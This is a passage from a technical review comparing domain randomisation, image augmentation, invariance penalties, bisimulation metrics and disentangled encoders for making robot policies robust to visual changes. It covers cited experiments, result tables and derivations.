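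In the VIRAL project, a humanoid robot walks between two tables, puts down one object and picks up another. Xue and colleagues report that it succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials, and that it kept working when they changed the lighting, the tablecloth and the type of table. Without any randomisation, its success rate in simulation fell to 65% of the full system's. VIRAL also uses an image encoder pretrained on a large image collection, so randomisation is not the only source of its robustness.

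*VLK* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a humanoid that walks through a laboratory scene. Without randomisation, the humanoid succeeded in 41% of trials under varied lighting and camera positions. Randomising only the camera raised this to 48%, only the lighting to 87%, and both to 90%. The argument for randomising visuals has hardly changed in a decade. *GeoLoco* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk over uneven ground, varies terrain materials, shadows and light colour so that the policy will rely on geometry instead of texture.

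These ablations are limited evidence about performance in the real world. *VLK* and the VIRAL project ran theirs in simulation, with the same kinds of variation that the fully randomised version had met in training. DoorMan's were apparently simulated too, since the best row of the table matches the scores at the end of its simulated training. Training with a disturbance naturally helps an agent cope with it. The real-world trials show that randomised agents can transfer, but the humanoid projects did not test an unrandomised agent on the same doors for comparison.

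### What to vary, and where it falls short

Engineers have to decide which visual features to randomise, and the presets in *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, illustrate the current range. The lowest level replaces half of the eligible textures, shifts the colour and intensity of the light, and switches shadows on or off at random. The middle level replaces 70% of the textures, changes how materials reflect light and moves the camera by up to 1 cm. The highest level adds lens distortion, zoom, changes to the robot's own colours and, in the 38 of the 100 tasks where they fit, up to three distracting objects.

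*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared such factors in vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. Varying the camera position and table height brought the largest gains, both in simulation and on a real robot, while purely visual changes brought less. In *VLK*, by contrast, lighting mattered far more than the camera. The tasks may explain the difference, because an error of a few centimetres that a walking robot can tolerate is often too large for a gripper. Changing the scene at every frame also worked better than changing it once per episode, improving real-world success by roughly 3 to 8% for backgrounds and camera positions.

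Real-world ablations are rarer, and some are very small. *AffordSim* (2026) tested robots on putting a banana on a plate, with ten trials per setting. Its best model succeeded in five trials when training had varied the background, lighting and object position. It succeeded in four without varied lighting, three without varied backgrounds and one without varied positions. A difference of one or two trials in ten could easily be chance, so only the effect of position stands out.

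Broad visual randomisation does not guarantee that a policy will transfer to the real world. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), image-based policies trained with extensive visual randomisation succeeded in 85% of real trials at inserting a peg and 56% at twisting on a table leg. At a drawer task, the policy succeeded in 84% of simulated trials but only 15% of real ones. All three tasks used the same randomisation recipe. The drawer failures could also come from errors in the simulated physics, which changing textures would not correct.

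*RoboRender* (2026) presents a more direct challenge. It uses a generative model to turn simulator footage into photorealistic video, then trains the robot on the result. In real tests, robots trained this way succeeded in 71% of trials on average, compared with about 20% for conventional randomisation and about 10% for the plain simulator. On tasks that involved opening something, which need visual precision, robots trained with randomisation never succeeded. The paper concludes that coarse changes of appearance are not enough. In another of its comparisons, the plain simulator reached 48%, randomisation 70% and generated video 80%, so the advantage of generated video varies a good deal.

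Generative models can also randomise recordings of real robots. *ReShoot* (2026) re-renders demonstrations with different-looking objects and scenes, and keeps the recorded movements as the correct actions. A policy trained only on the original recordings failed in all 40 trials with objects in new colours, while a policy trained on both the original and re-rendered recordings succeeded in 47.5%. Under the original conditions, however, the policy trained on both succeeded in 50% of 20 trials, compared with 70% for the policy trained only on the originals. With so few trials, this difference may be chance, or added variety may slightly reduce performance on familiar visuals.

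Depth cameras measure distance instead of colour, which removes the problem of table colour but introduces sensor faults. In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) randomise these faults for a walking humanoid. Their simulator leaves holes where the images from the camera's two lenses disagree, adds noise that depends on distance, disables 0.1% of the pixels and delays the picture by two to four frames. Besides randomising the faults, they add a training term that penalises differences between the features of a clean depth image and those of its corrupted copy.

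### An experiment with forty agents

We can't tell from these success rates whether the network has stopped representing appearance, as Sadeghi and Levine supposed. Dai and colleagues compared the behaviour and layers of agents trained with and without randomisation. They trained eight kinds of agent, one for each combination of robot (Fetch or Jaco), visuals (the simulator's plain default or random) and input (with or without proprioception). They trained each kind five times from different random starting weights.

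For the randomised agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step, about seven times per second. It did not vary the physics or the lighting. Each agent trained for up to 20 million steps. All eight kinds of agent used the network described earlier, so differences between them should reflect the training conditions.

In testing, the ball appeared at each of 80 fixed positions for Fetch and 250 for Jaco, and the agent had 20 steps (three seconds) to reach it, compared with 100 steps in training. The shorter limit reduces how often an arm waving about hits the target by accident.

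Jaco is harder to control from images than Fetch because its targets appear in a three-dimensional area, its actions set joint speeds, and its arm looks much the same all over. The differences between agents are therefore larger for Jaco.

### How the agents behaved

The test conditions included changes that no agent had seen in training. Dai and colleagues added a second object to the scene, either a yellow ball of the target's size or a red object of a different shape. They also dimmed the light, added random noise to the pixels, made the ground reflective, moved the camera by 20 cm and made the robot invisible. The table gives average success rates for three kinds of Jaco agent.

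| Test condition | Plain training, with proprioception | Randomised, with proprioception | Randomised, without proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's plain visuals | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.650 |
| Yellow ball added | 0.451 | 0.987 | 0.640 |
| Red cube added | 0.258 | 0.970 | 0.636 |
| Dim light | 0.587 | 0.442 | 0.473 |
| Pixel noise | 0.478 | 0.896 | 0.575 |
| Reflective ground | 0.618 | 0.946 | 0.429 |
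| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.141 |
| Robot invisible | 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.007 |

With proprioception, randomisation made Jaco much more robust to distractors, noise and reflections, none of which appeared in its training. The red cube is the hardest distractor because it shares the colour that identifies the target. An agent trained on plain visuals can succeed by looking for anything red, but this strategy fails when the red cube is present.

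However, the figure of 0.970 depends on where the cube lies. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agent of each kind with the distractors in nine different places. With the cube, the randomised agent's average success rate was 0.46, more than double the 0.20 of the agent trained on plain visuals. Dai and colleagues describe the effect of position as relatively small, but the randomised agent's drop from 0.970 is large.

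Dim light is the clearest exception to the benefit of randomisation. Success fell to 0.442 with randomisation and 0.587 without it. Training had varied the colour of individual surfaces but never the brightness of the whole scene, so a darker image was new to both agents. Randomisation did not help the Fetch agents in dim light either. Dai and colleagues concluded that varying colours and textures helps with local changes, such as an added object, but has less consistent effects when the whole image changes. DoorMan and *VLK* are consistent with this, since their agents trained under varied lighting and benefited from it.

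The invisible-arm test shows how randomisation can change which input an agent uses. The randomised agent with proprioception still succeeded 92% of the time, so it must have located its arm almost entirely from the joint readings. The agent trained on plain visuals had the same readings but almost always failed, because it had learned to look for its arm in the image. When the arm changes colour and texture at every step, the joint readings are probably easier to learn from than the image.

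The randomised Jaco agents without proprioception succeeded almost every time on random visuals but only 65% of the time on the simulator's plain visuals. This was the least expected result, because the plain scene is simpler and one would expect it to fall within the range of the random ones. Dai and colleagues called this overfitting to the randomised visuals. They first suspected that the flickering caused it, but further agents trained with visuals that changed only at the start of each episode showed the same gap.

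This result fits poorly with the idea that a new environment will look like one more variation, because the new environment was the simulator's own default. The reason may be that random scenes hardly ever have plain colours on every surface, so training almost never shows such scenes even if the range of variation includes them. The gap disappeared with proprioception, so the difficulty seems to be in locating the arm rather than the ball.

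### The scores, layer by layer

Dai and colleagues computed entanglement scores for the agents' internal representations, using the test conditions as labels, so a high score means that images from different conditions mix. If there are eight equally common conditions, the maximum score is about 2.1.

| Robot | Training visuals | Proprioception | First convolutional | Second convolutional | Fully connected | LSTM |
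|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Plain | No | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch | Plain | Yes | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Jaco | Plain | No | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Jaco | Plain | Yes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
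| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.37 |

Entanglement scores generally rise with depth, although three of the four Jaco agents dip slightly at the second convolutional layer. The first layers respond to local colour and texture, so their activations change strongly with the test condition. Later layers combine this information into something closer to a movement, and the conditions become harder to tell apart, even in agents that never saw a random texture.

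Randomised agents also score higher than their plain counterparts in all sixteen comparisons, though the size of the difference varies widely. With proprioception, the LSTM score rises from 0.66 to 1.37 for Jaco and from 0.45 to 1.15 for Fetch. For the Jaco agent without proprioception, which lost a third of its success on plain visuals, it rises only from 0.68 to 0.73.

Dai and colleagues read the scores as support for the view that randomisation makes agents "largely invariant to nuisance visual factors", rather than leading them to recognise each visual condition and use a different strategy for it. They think the higher scores help explain why randomised agents cope with changes they have never seen. The scores are the first numerical evidence in this line of work for what Sadeghi and Levine had inferred from flights, though how much such scores can establish is disputed.

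Two-dimensional plots of the activations showed more detail for the Jaco agents with proprioception. Images with distractors mixed with ordinary images whether or not the agent had trained on random visuals. Images with a reflective ground mixed with ordinary images only in the randomised agent, which fits its higher success rate in that test. Dim and noisy images were the most separate from ordinary ones. Images from the moved camera also mixed with ordinary images, even though moving the camera cut the success rate to below 40%.

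### Filters, redundancy and memory

The study also compared the agents' weights. A convolutional filter is a small grid of numbers, and a Fourier transform describes it as a sum of wave patterns. A filter with random weights spreads its power almost evenly over the patterns, while a filter that detects edges concentrates it in a few. By this measure, randomisation produced more organised filters in the first layer, but in the second layer it produced larger weights instead. In Fetch agents trained on plain visuals, the second-layer filters responded mostly to red, the colour of the ball, while in randomised agents they responded to oriented patterns of red and blue. Detecting red is enough to find the ball when nothing else in the scene is red, but random textures often contain red patches.

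Dai and colleagues expected randomised agents to be more redundant, spreading information over more units so that losing any one would matter less. They tested this by switching off one convolutional channel at a time and measuring success again. The first version of the paper, from December 2019, reported greater redundancy because randomised agents held up better when the images were also noisy. The February 2020 revision replaced "redundant" with "robust" in the abstract. Its analysis found that randomisation had not reduced how much success varied with which channel was missing, and that the randomised agents had simply started from a higher success rate. *Neurocomputing* published a peer-reviewed version in 2022, with Tamara Gerbert as an additional author.

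In the last test, Dai and colleagues removed the agent's memory by freezing the LSTM layer's hidden state, the information it carries forward, at its average value. The agent could then act only on the current image and joint readings.

| Robot | Training visuals | Proprioception | Normal success | Success with frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Plain | No | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Fetch | Plain | Yes | 1.000 | 0.990 |
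| Fetch | Randomised | No | 0.983 | 0.658 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 0.997 | 0.838 |
| Jaco | Plain | No | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| Jaco | Plain | Yes | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 0.991 | 0.746 |

Freezing the memory lowered the performance of agents trained on plain visuals by at most 8 percentage points. It lowered the performance of the randomised agents by 16 to 33 points, even though all these tests used the same plain scene. In an earlier test, most agents still worked after the researchers reset the LSTM layer's weights to their initial random values, which suggested that training the layer was largely unnecessary. The two results are compatible because a layer with random weights can still carry information forward in time.

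An agent trained with randomised visuals sees the ball and arm against a new background at every step, so combining several images may help it distinguish them from the changing background. If so, part of its robustness comes from comparing images over time, and a test of how its early layers encode single images would not measure that part.

Dai and colleagues also suggested a use for these findings where randomisation is impractical or impossible. If networks trained with randomisation reliably have certain properties, such as spatially organised filters, engineers could add a term to the training objective that rewards those properties directly.

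## The case for training invariance in directly

Domain randomisation gives an agent no explicit information about which changes matter. The agent has to learn from rewards alone, over many noisy episodes, that table colour, for example, never affects the reward. The designer, who wrote the code that changes the colour, already knows this. Supporters of a more direct approach argue that this knowledge should be built into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

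A test with photographs shows why feedback on success may not be enough. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It correctly classified 95% of images like those in training but only 40% of the test images, which is worse than chance. Brightness predicted every training label, so the classifier could not learn from the labels that brightness was irrelevant. The researchers had to supply that information themselves. They did so by recolouring the training images at random, which raised test accuracy to 84%.

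### A penalty on differences

Slaoui and colleagues supply the information as a penalty. Their agent acts and earns rewards in a single domain, such as a game with a white background. For each image s it sees there, the simulator also produces φ(s), which shows the same situation in a randomly chosen colour. Training minimises

L = L_RL + λ · E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖².

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, f(s) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and E is an average over the images and recolourings. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises a difference between the two vectors. The recoloured images affect only the penalty, so learning the task remains as easy as with one background. The first term discourages collapse, because an agent with the same representation for every image could not earn much reward.

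### From similar actions to similar returns

The method's theoretical motivation is a bound on how much an agent's expected return can differ between two visual domains. Let δ be the largest difference between the two domains' images of the same situation. Let K be the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its action probabilities and the change in the image that caused it. With η₁ and η₂ as the expected returns, r_max as the largest possible reward and γ as the discount per step, Slaoui and colleagues prove that

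|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2 r_max Σ_t γ^t min(1, (t + 1)Kδ) ≤ 2 r_max Kδ / (1 − γ)².

The proof follows the same policy through both domains from the same starting point. At the first step, the two sets of action probabilities differ by at most Kδ. Different actions can lead to different states, so the state probabilities differ by at most Kδ one step later, and by at most tKδ after t steps. The next choice of action adds at most another Kδ, for a total difference of at most (t + 1)Kδ. The expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most 2 r_max times this total difference. Discounting and summing over steps gives the first bound, which includes a minimum because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The second bound follows because Σ(t + 1)γ^t = 1/(1 − γ)².

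The second bound is very loose for long tasks. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000 Kδ. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so they can differ by at most 200, and the bound is informative only if Kδ is below 0.01. The bound supports the general aim of reducing K, but it is too loose to certify a practical agent.

The penalty also does not control K directly. It reduces average differences between features, whereas K concerns the worst case and the policy's output. Slaoui and colleagues therefore checked the connection in their small grid world by training 20 agents for each value of λ. As λ increased, both the bound and the actual difference in returns fell. Agents trained on only one value of the irrelevant number, with the penalty, always took the same route under both values, unlike the randomised agents.

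### Results on a pole and a racing car

In Cartpole, a pole-balancing game, Slaoui and colleagues trained three agents for the same number of steps: one on a white background, one on randomly coloured backgrounds, and one on white with the penalty. When the random colours came from an eighth of the cube of all red, green and blue values, the agent trained on them learned more slowly than the others. When they came from half the cube, it also ended with a lower score. In both cases, the agent trained with the penalty learned about as fast as the one trained on white without it, and its scores stayed high across the colours.

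The penalised agent's estimates of future reward also varied least across background colours, with a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with 6.2 for the randomised agent and 10.1 for the ordinary one. Randomisation therefore reduced the influence of colour, but by less than the penalty did.

Slaoui and colleagues also trained agents on two groups of colours, one very dark and one very light. In a t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer, the randomised agent's activations for dark and light backgrounds formed clearly separate groups, while the penalised agent's activations were mixed together. A gap between the groups may make it easier for a network to learn a separate policy for each. Dai and colleagues concluded the opposite about randomised agents, perhaps because their simulator varied many textures at once instead of one background colour.

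CarRacing, in which the agent drives around a track, was a harder test because part of the background could take any colour in the cube. Agents trained with plain randomisation failed to learn the task, as did those trained with EPOpt, a variant that trains only on the domains where the agent scores below average. The penalised agents learned to drive and kept their scores across the colours, and they generalised better at the higher λ. Of two standard methods against overfitting, dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation only slightly, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, did not improve it.

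This failure is evidence that randomisation is inefficient, but not that it cannot work over the full range of colours, because the training budget was fixed and the range was wide from the start. The Rubik's Cube project widened its ranges gradually, and the humanoid projects succeeded with far more visual variety.

The penalty is limited by the range of changes it covers. Slaoui and colleagues tested Cartpole agents on greys darker than any colour in their training range, and both the penalised and the randomised agents did poorly. They concluded that the training range should be as wide as possible and include the conditions the agent will meet.

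They also compared penalising the hidden layer with penalising the policy's output, which Aractingi and colleagues had proposed. A stronger output penalty made behaviour more consistent across colours but interfered with learning the task. Changing the strength of the hidden-layer penalty affected only generalisation. They attributed the interference to competition between the reward and the penalty when both act directly on the output.

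### Altering stored images

The penalty requires two images of the same situation, which a simulator can easily render but a real camera cannot. Image augmentation avoids this by altering images the agent has already seen. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. The agent acts on the unaltered image.
2. It stores the image, its action, the reward and the next image in a replay buffer.
3. Training later draws stored steps from the buffer and alters their images at random.
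4. The network learns from the altered images, with the recorded action and reward unchanged.

Unlike domain randomisation, which changes the simulated world before the agent sees it, augmentation changes the finished image, so it also works on recordings from a real robot. But this limits the changes it can make. It can tint the whole image, for example, but it can't recolour only the table unless the table's pixels have been identified.

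Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, introduced a simple version called DrQ. It pads each side of an 84 by 84 image by 4 pixels, then cuts out a random 84 by 84 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Without these shifts, larger image encoders performed worse than smaller ones because they overfitted, but encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters performed about equally well once the shifts were added.

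Shifting the image slightly helps an agent learn from limited data but does little to prepare it for a new table colour. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, distinguish such weak augmentations from strong ones, which improve generalisation but make learning slower or less stable. One strong augmentation is random convolution, which Lee and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning. It passes the image through a single convolutional layer with random weights, which are redrawn at every training iteration. This changes colours and textures throughout the image but mostly preserves shapes.

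Lee and colleagues combined random convolution with a penalty on the difference between the hidden features of the clean and altered images, much like Slaoui's. They tested this in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. After training on one level, ordinary agents succeeded 34.6% of the time with unseen backgrounds. Random convolution alone raised this to 76.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 78.1%. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.5 points, the gain from the penalty could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from varying the images, which weakens the case that an explicit penalty is essential.

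### Keeping altered images out of the policy

Hansen and Wang's method, SODA, trains the policy only on clean images and uses altered images in a separate task. In that task, the encoder processes an altered image, and a small additional network uses the output to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the clean original. The policy shares the encoder, so it should benefit from the invariance without learning from altered images.

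SODA also uses a new augmentation, random overlay, which blends each image equally with an unrelated photograph. The table gives average returns on a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a yellow cube onto a red disc. A return of 25 means the cube spends more than half the episode on the disc. The randomised agents saw the same random colours in training as in the test.

| Training method | Training scene | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
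|---|---|---|---|
| No strong augmentation | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Overlay, policy learns from altered images | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Overlay, SODA | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| Random convolution, policy learns from altered images | 0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| Random convolution, SODA | 14.4 | 1.4 | −4.5 |

Keeping the altered images out of policy learning helped with both augmentations. But the choice of augmentation mattered even more, since SODA with random convolution did worse on new visuals than either domain randomisation or no strong augmentation. This may be partly because random convolution recolours the cube and disc as well as the background. Each figure averages only five runs, and the results for domain randomisation varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 7.

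### Why altered targets make learning unstable

DrQ and many related methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in situation s. For each stored step, training moves this estimate towards a target,

y = r + γ Q_tgt(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next image, a′ is the next action and Q_tgt is a slowly updated copy of the network. The target therefore depends partly on the network's own estimates.

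Suppose the network gives the next image, s′, a value of 8 with a pink tint and 12 with a green one. If training tints s′ at random, the target for the same stored step will change with the tint. The network learns from these inconsistent targets and then uses the resulting estimates to compute new targets, so the errors can grow. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identified this as one of two causes of instability. The other is that altered images can dominate training before the network has learned to estimate values for unaltered ones.

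DrQ addresses the first problem by averaging the target over several altered copies of s′, usually two. SVEA, the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, leaves s′ unaltered. It computes y from the clean next image and uses it as the target for both a clean and an altered copy of the current image. If q and q̃ are the two estimates, the loss with equal weights is

½(q − y)² + ½(q̃ − y)² = ((q + q̃)/2 − y)² + ¼(q − q̃)².

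The rearrangement on the right shows that SVEA implicitly includes an invariance penalty. The first term moves the average estimate towards the target, and the second penalises any difference between the estimates for the clean and altered images. This penalty works on the same principle as Slaoui's, but acts on values instead of features.

Hansen and colleagues compared these choices on a simulated Kinova arm, using test scenes that varied the camera position, colours, lighting and background. Each figure is the fraction of successful trials.

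| Method | Reaching, training scene | Reaching, test scenes | Pushing, training scene | Pushing, test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Adding random convolution to DrQ made reaching more robust but nearly prevented the agent from learning to push. SVEA kept most of the training performance and did better in the test scenes. The agent in the second row also reached more reliably in unfamiliar scenes than in its own training scene. Hansen and colleagues suggest that it had learned only from altered images. Dai's randomised Jaco agents without proprioception similarly did worse on the simulator's plain visuals.

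Pham and colleagues note that augmentation still tends to slow learning and make it less stable. Their newer system, DeGuV, adds two components to SVEA. A small network uses the depth image, which recolouring does not affect, to choose which pixels of the colour image to erase. A contrastive loss then brings the features of a clean image and its altered copy together and pushes the features of different situations apart, which also discourages collapse.

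Choi, Lee and colleagues argue in *Environment Agnostic Representation for Visual Reinforcement learning* that no set of training variations can cover everything an agent might meet. They split the features of each altered frame into a part for the policy and a remainder for the visual environment. They then add the policy part of one frame to the remainder of the next, which was altered differently. The sum should match the features of the first frame under the second alteration. Their method still learns this split from augmented images, so it reduces the reliance on chosen variations but does not remove it.

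### Distances based on behaviour

Augmentation requires designers to know the nuisances in advance, as Bertran and colleagues point out. Behavioural metrics try to avoid this by comparing what happens after two images instead of how they look. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

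d(x, y) = max_a [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a); d) ].

The first term is the difference in reward after action a. The second is the Wasserstein distance, W, between the distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching the possible next states of x with those of y. The definition is recursive, because d also measures the distance between matched states. It still has a unique solution, because the discount γ is below 1 and applying the formula repeatedly converges.

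As Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) put it in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, "Pixels can change, but bisimilarity will stay the same." For example, if two images show the ball and arm in the same positions but with different table colours, any action earns the same reward in both, so the first term is 0. The colours do not affect how the ball and arm move, so each possible next state on one table has an equally likely partner on the other with the same positions. If all such pairs have distance 0, the second term is 0 as well. Distance 0 therefore satisfies the formula, and because the solution is unique, it must be the distance between the two images. Nobody had to list table colour as a nuisance to get this result.

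The best achievable returns from two states also never differ by more than the distance d between them, so an agent that merges states that are close under d loses little return.

Zhang and colleagues turned the metric into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It draws pairs of stored images and trains the encoder so that the distance between their representations matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between their predicted next representations. A second network predicts the next representations as Gaussian distributions, because the distance between two Gaussians has a simple formula. They tested DBC on control tasks with videos playing in the background, and on simulated highway driving with changing clouds, weather and time of day.

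### What the approximations lose

Computing the exact metric is impractical for images. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the computation grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by about 32. The calculation also requires the true probability of every next state, but an agent has only samples, and estimates of the metric from samples are generally biased.

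Practical methods therefore replace parts of the formula, and each replacement weakens the guarantee. DBC assumes Gaussian predictions and uses a different Wasserstein distance from the original metric. It also samples the two actions independently, which can give a state a nonzero distance from itself. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) adds that with a learned prediction model, a unique and bounded metric exists only under extra conditions. If these fail, the size of DBC's representations can grow without bound.

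MICo replaces the best matching of next states with independent random draws. The distance can then be learned from samples, and it still bounds the difference in value between states under the current policy. But independent draws cause the same problem as independent actions. If the next state is random, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself, and two images that differ only in table colour are then as far apart as each is from itself. Colour still has no effect on the distance, but a distance of 0 no longer identifies equivalent images. Castro and colleagues note that earlier methods either assume particular kinds of transition, such as deterministic or Gaussian ones, or are applied where their guarantees do not hold.

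Replacing the maximum over actions with the current policy's behaviour, as DBC does, causes a more serious problem. Suppose the ball is 20 cm to the left of the gripper in one image and 20 cm to the right in another. A good policy reaches it in the same number of steps in both and earns the same reward at each step. The distance between the images is therefore 0, so training pushes the agent to represent them alike even though they require opposite movements. Efroni and colleagues would call this over-abstraction. The original metric avoids it because moving left brings the gripper closer to the ball in only one of the images. Bertran and colleagues also discuss a variant, the policy similarity metric, that distinguishes the two situations by comparing actions instead of rewards.

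Sparse rewards cause a similar problem early in training. If the agent has not yet reached the ball, every recorded reward is 0, and a distance of 0 between all images fits the data perfectly. In a large study of distracting visuals, Luo and colleagues examined whether metrics like these help in practice.

### When a visual change requires a different action

The main objection to training invariance in directly is that some visual changes require a different action. Flipping an image of the reaching task moves the ball to the other side of the arm, whereas a photograph of a dog keeps its label when flipped. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that many standard image changes would not preserve the reward, and they limited DrQ to small shifts partly for this reason. Recolouring the whole image can also do harm if the agent has to find a red ball beside a yellow one. An invariance penalty only specifies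 what the agent should ignore, so poorly chosen alterations teach it to ignore something it needs.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, respond by training for both invariance and sensitivity. They fine-tune vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning in simulation, on a task of placing an object on a plate. For each image o, they create two variants. The task-preserving image o_p keeps the robot, target and plate but removes distracting objects and changes the background. In the task-altering image o_a, the simulator has moved or turned the target object. The loss is

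L = L_PPO + α·KL(π(o) ‖ π(o_p)) − β·min(c, KL(π(o) ‖ π(o_a))).

L_PPO is the loss for proximal policy optimisation, π(o) is the distribution over actions for image o, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term penalises a change in action when only nuisances differ, and the third rewards a change when the target has moved. The cap c stops training from increasing that change without limit. Both terms act on the policy's output, an approach that Slaoui and colleagues had found harmful in Cartpole. One difference is that these models had already learned from about 16,000 demonstrations, so they could act competently before the penalty was applied.

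The team tested two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, under four changes that training had not included. The comparison agents were trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the two extra terms. Their training scenes already varied in table texture, objects and positions, so the comparison shows what explicit guidance adds to moderate randomisation. The table shows the percentage of successful trials. "Clutter" is an average over scenes with two to eight distracting objects.

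| Model | Training loss | Table texture | Lighting | Target position | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Standard | 87.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| OpenVLA | Both terms | 94.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| π0.5 | Standard | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5 | Invariance only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| π0.5 | Sensitivity only | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
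| π0.5 | Both terms | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

Performance improved under new lighting even though lighting was fixed throughout training and in the paired images. Invariance to some nuisances therefore carried over to another, which partly answers the concern that designers must list every nuisance in advance. OpenVLA also learned faster with explicit guidance, reaching 90% success in a familiar scene after about 80 training steps, compared with about 240 with the standard loss.

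The evidence for the sensitivity term is weaker. On its own, it slightly lowered success when the target was in a new position, the change it was designed for. Adding it to the invariance term raised the average by 4 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from new textures and lighting. Even that may overstate its effect, because in a separate test of the invariance term alone, Peng and colleagues got their best results with α = 1, and the improvement for new textures was larger than in the table. The sensitivity term encourages the policy to change its action but doesn't indicate which new action is correct, so the agent still has to learn that from reward.

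In another experiment, the task-preserving image showed the same scene from a different camera angle. Training covered rotations of up to 20 degrees, and within this range the success rate was about 70% with either the new loss or the standard one. At 28 degrees, it was 33% with the new loss and 21% with the standard one. Even with the new loss, success fell by more than half just outside the training range, much as Slaoui's agents failed on unfamiliar greys.

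All these tests used a simulator, which supplied exact outlines of the robot, target and plate for making the paired images. On a real robot, a separate segmentation model would have to estimate these outlines, and a mistake could erase part of the target from an image that is supposed to preserve the task.

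## The case for separating visual factors or inheriting features

Randomisation, augmentation and invariance penalties all require someone to choose the variations in advance. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, object that designers may not know where an agent will work. A variation that is irrelevant to one task may also matter in a later one. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, give the example of a robot that stacks a blue cube and later has to stack a red one. If training has erased the cube's colour from the network, the robot must learn to see colour again before it can do the new task.

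One approach is to keep every visual factor but store each in its own part of the representation, so that a new table colour changes only the part that holds table colour. Another is to use an encoder already trained on so many images that its features are robust to most changes in appearance.

### Learning to see before learning to act

DARLA was an early attempt at the first approach. The agent begins by collecting images without any reward, and an encoder learns to compress each image x into a vector z of 32 numbers, from which a decoder redraws the image. Training maximises

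E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards redrawing the image accurately. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's output, a probability distribution over z, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. Every dimension that carries information about the image moves q away from p and adds to the penalty. When β is well above 1, the penalty pushes the encoder to use few dimensions, and it tends to give each independent factor its own dimension. In images of a Jaco arm, DARLA's encoder used only 8 of its 32 dimensions, while a version with a lower β used all 32 and mixed camera, object and arm movements together.

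The encoder then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a policy on z. In one test, an agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room, then had to do the same in a pink one. In another, the Jaco arm had to reach objects of new colours, filmed from new camera positions, and later work from real camera images. Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 270% over their comparison agents. They also trained encoders with different values of β and found a correlation of 0.6 between how well an encoder separated the factors and how well the agent transferred to the pink room.

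These results also depended on varied images. In the room test, the encoder's training images showed every object in every room, so it had seen cans in the pink room, though never with a reward. DARLA did not have to practise the task in every combination of object and room, however. For the Jaco arm, the simulator changed the colours of the table and object in every episode.

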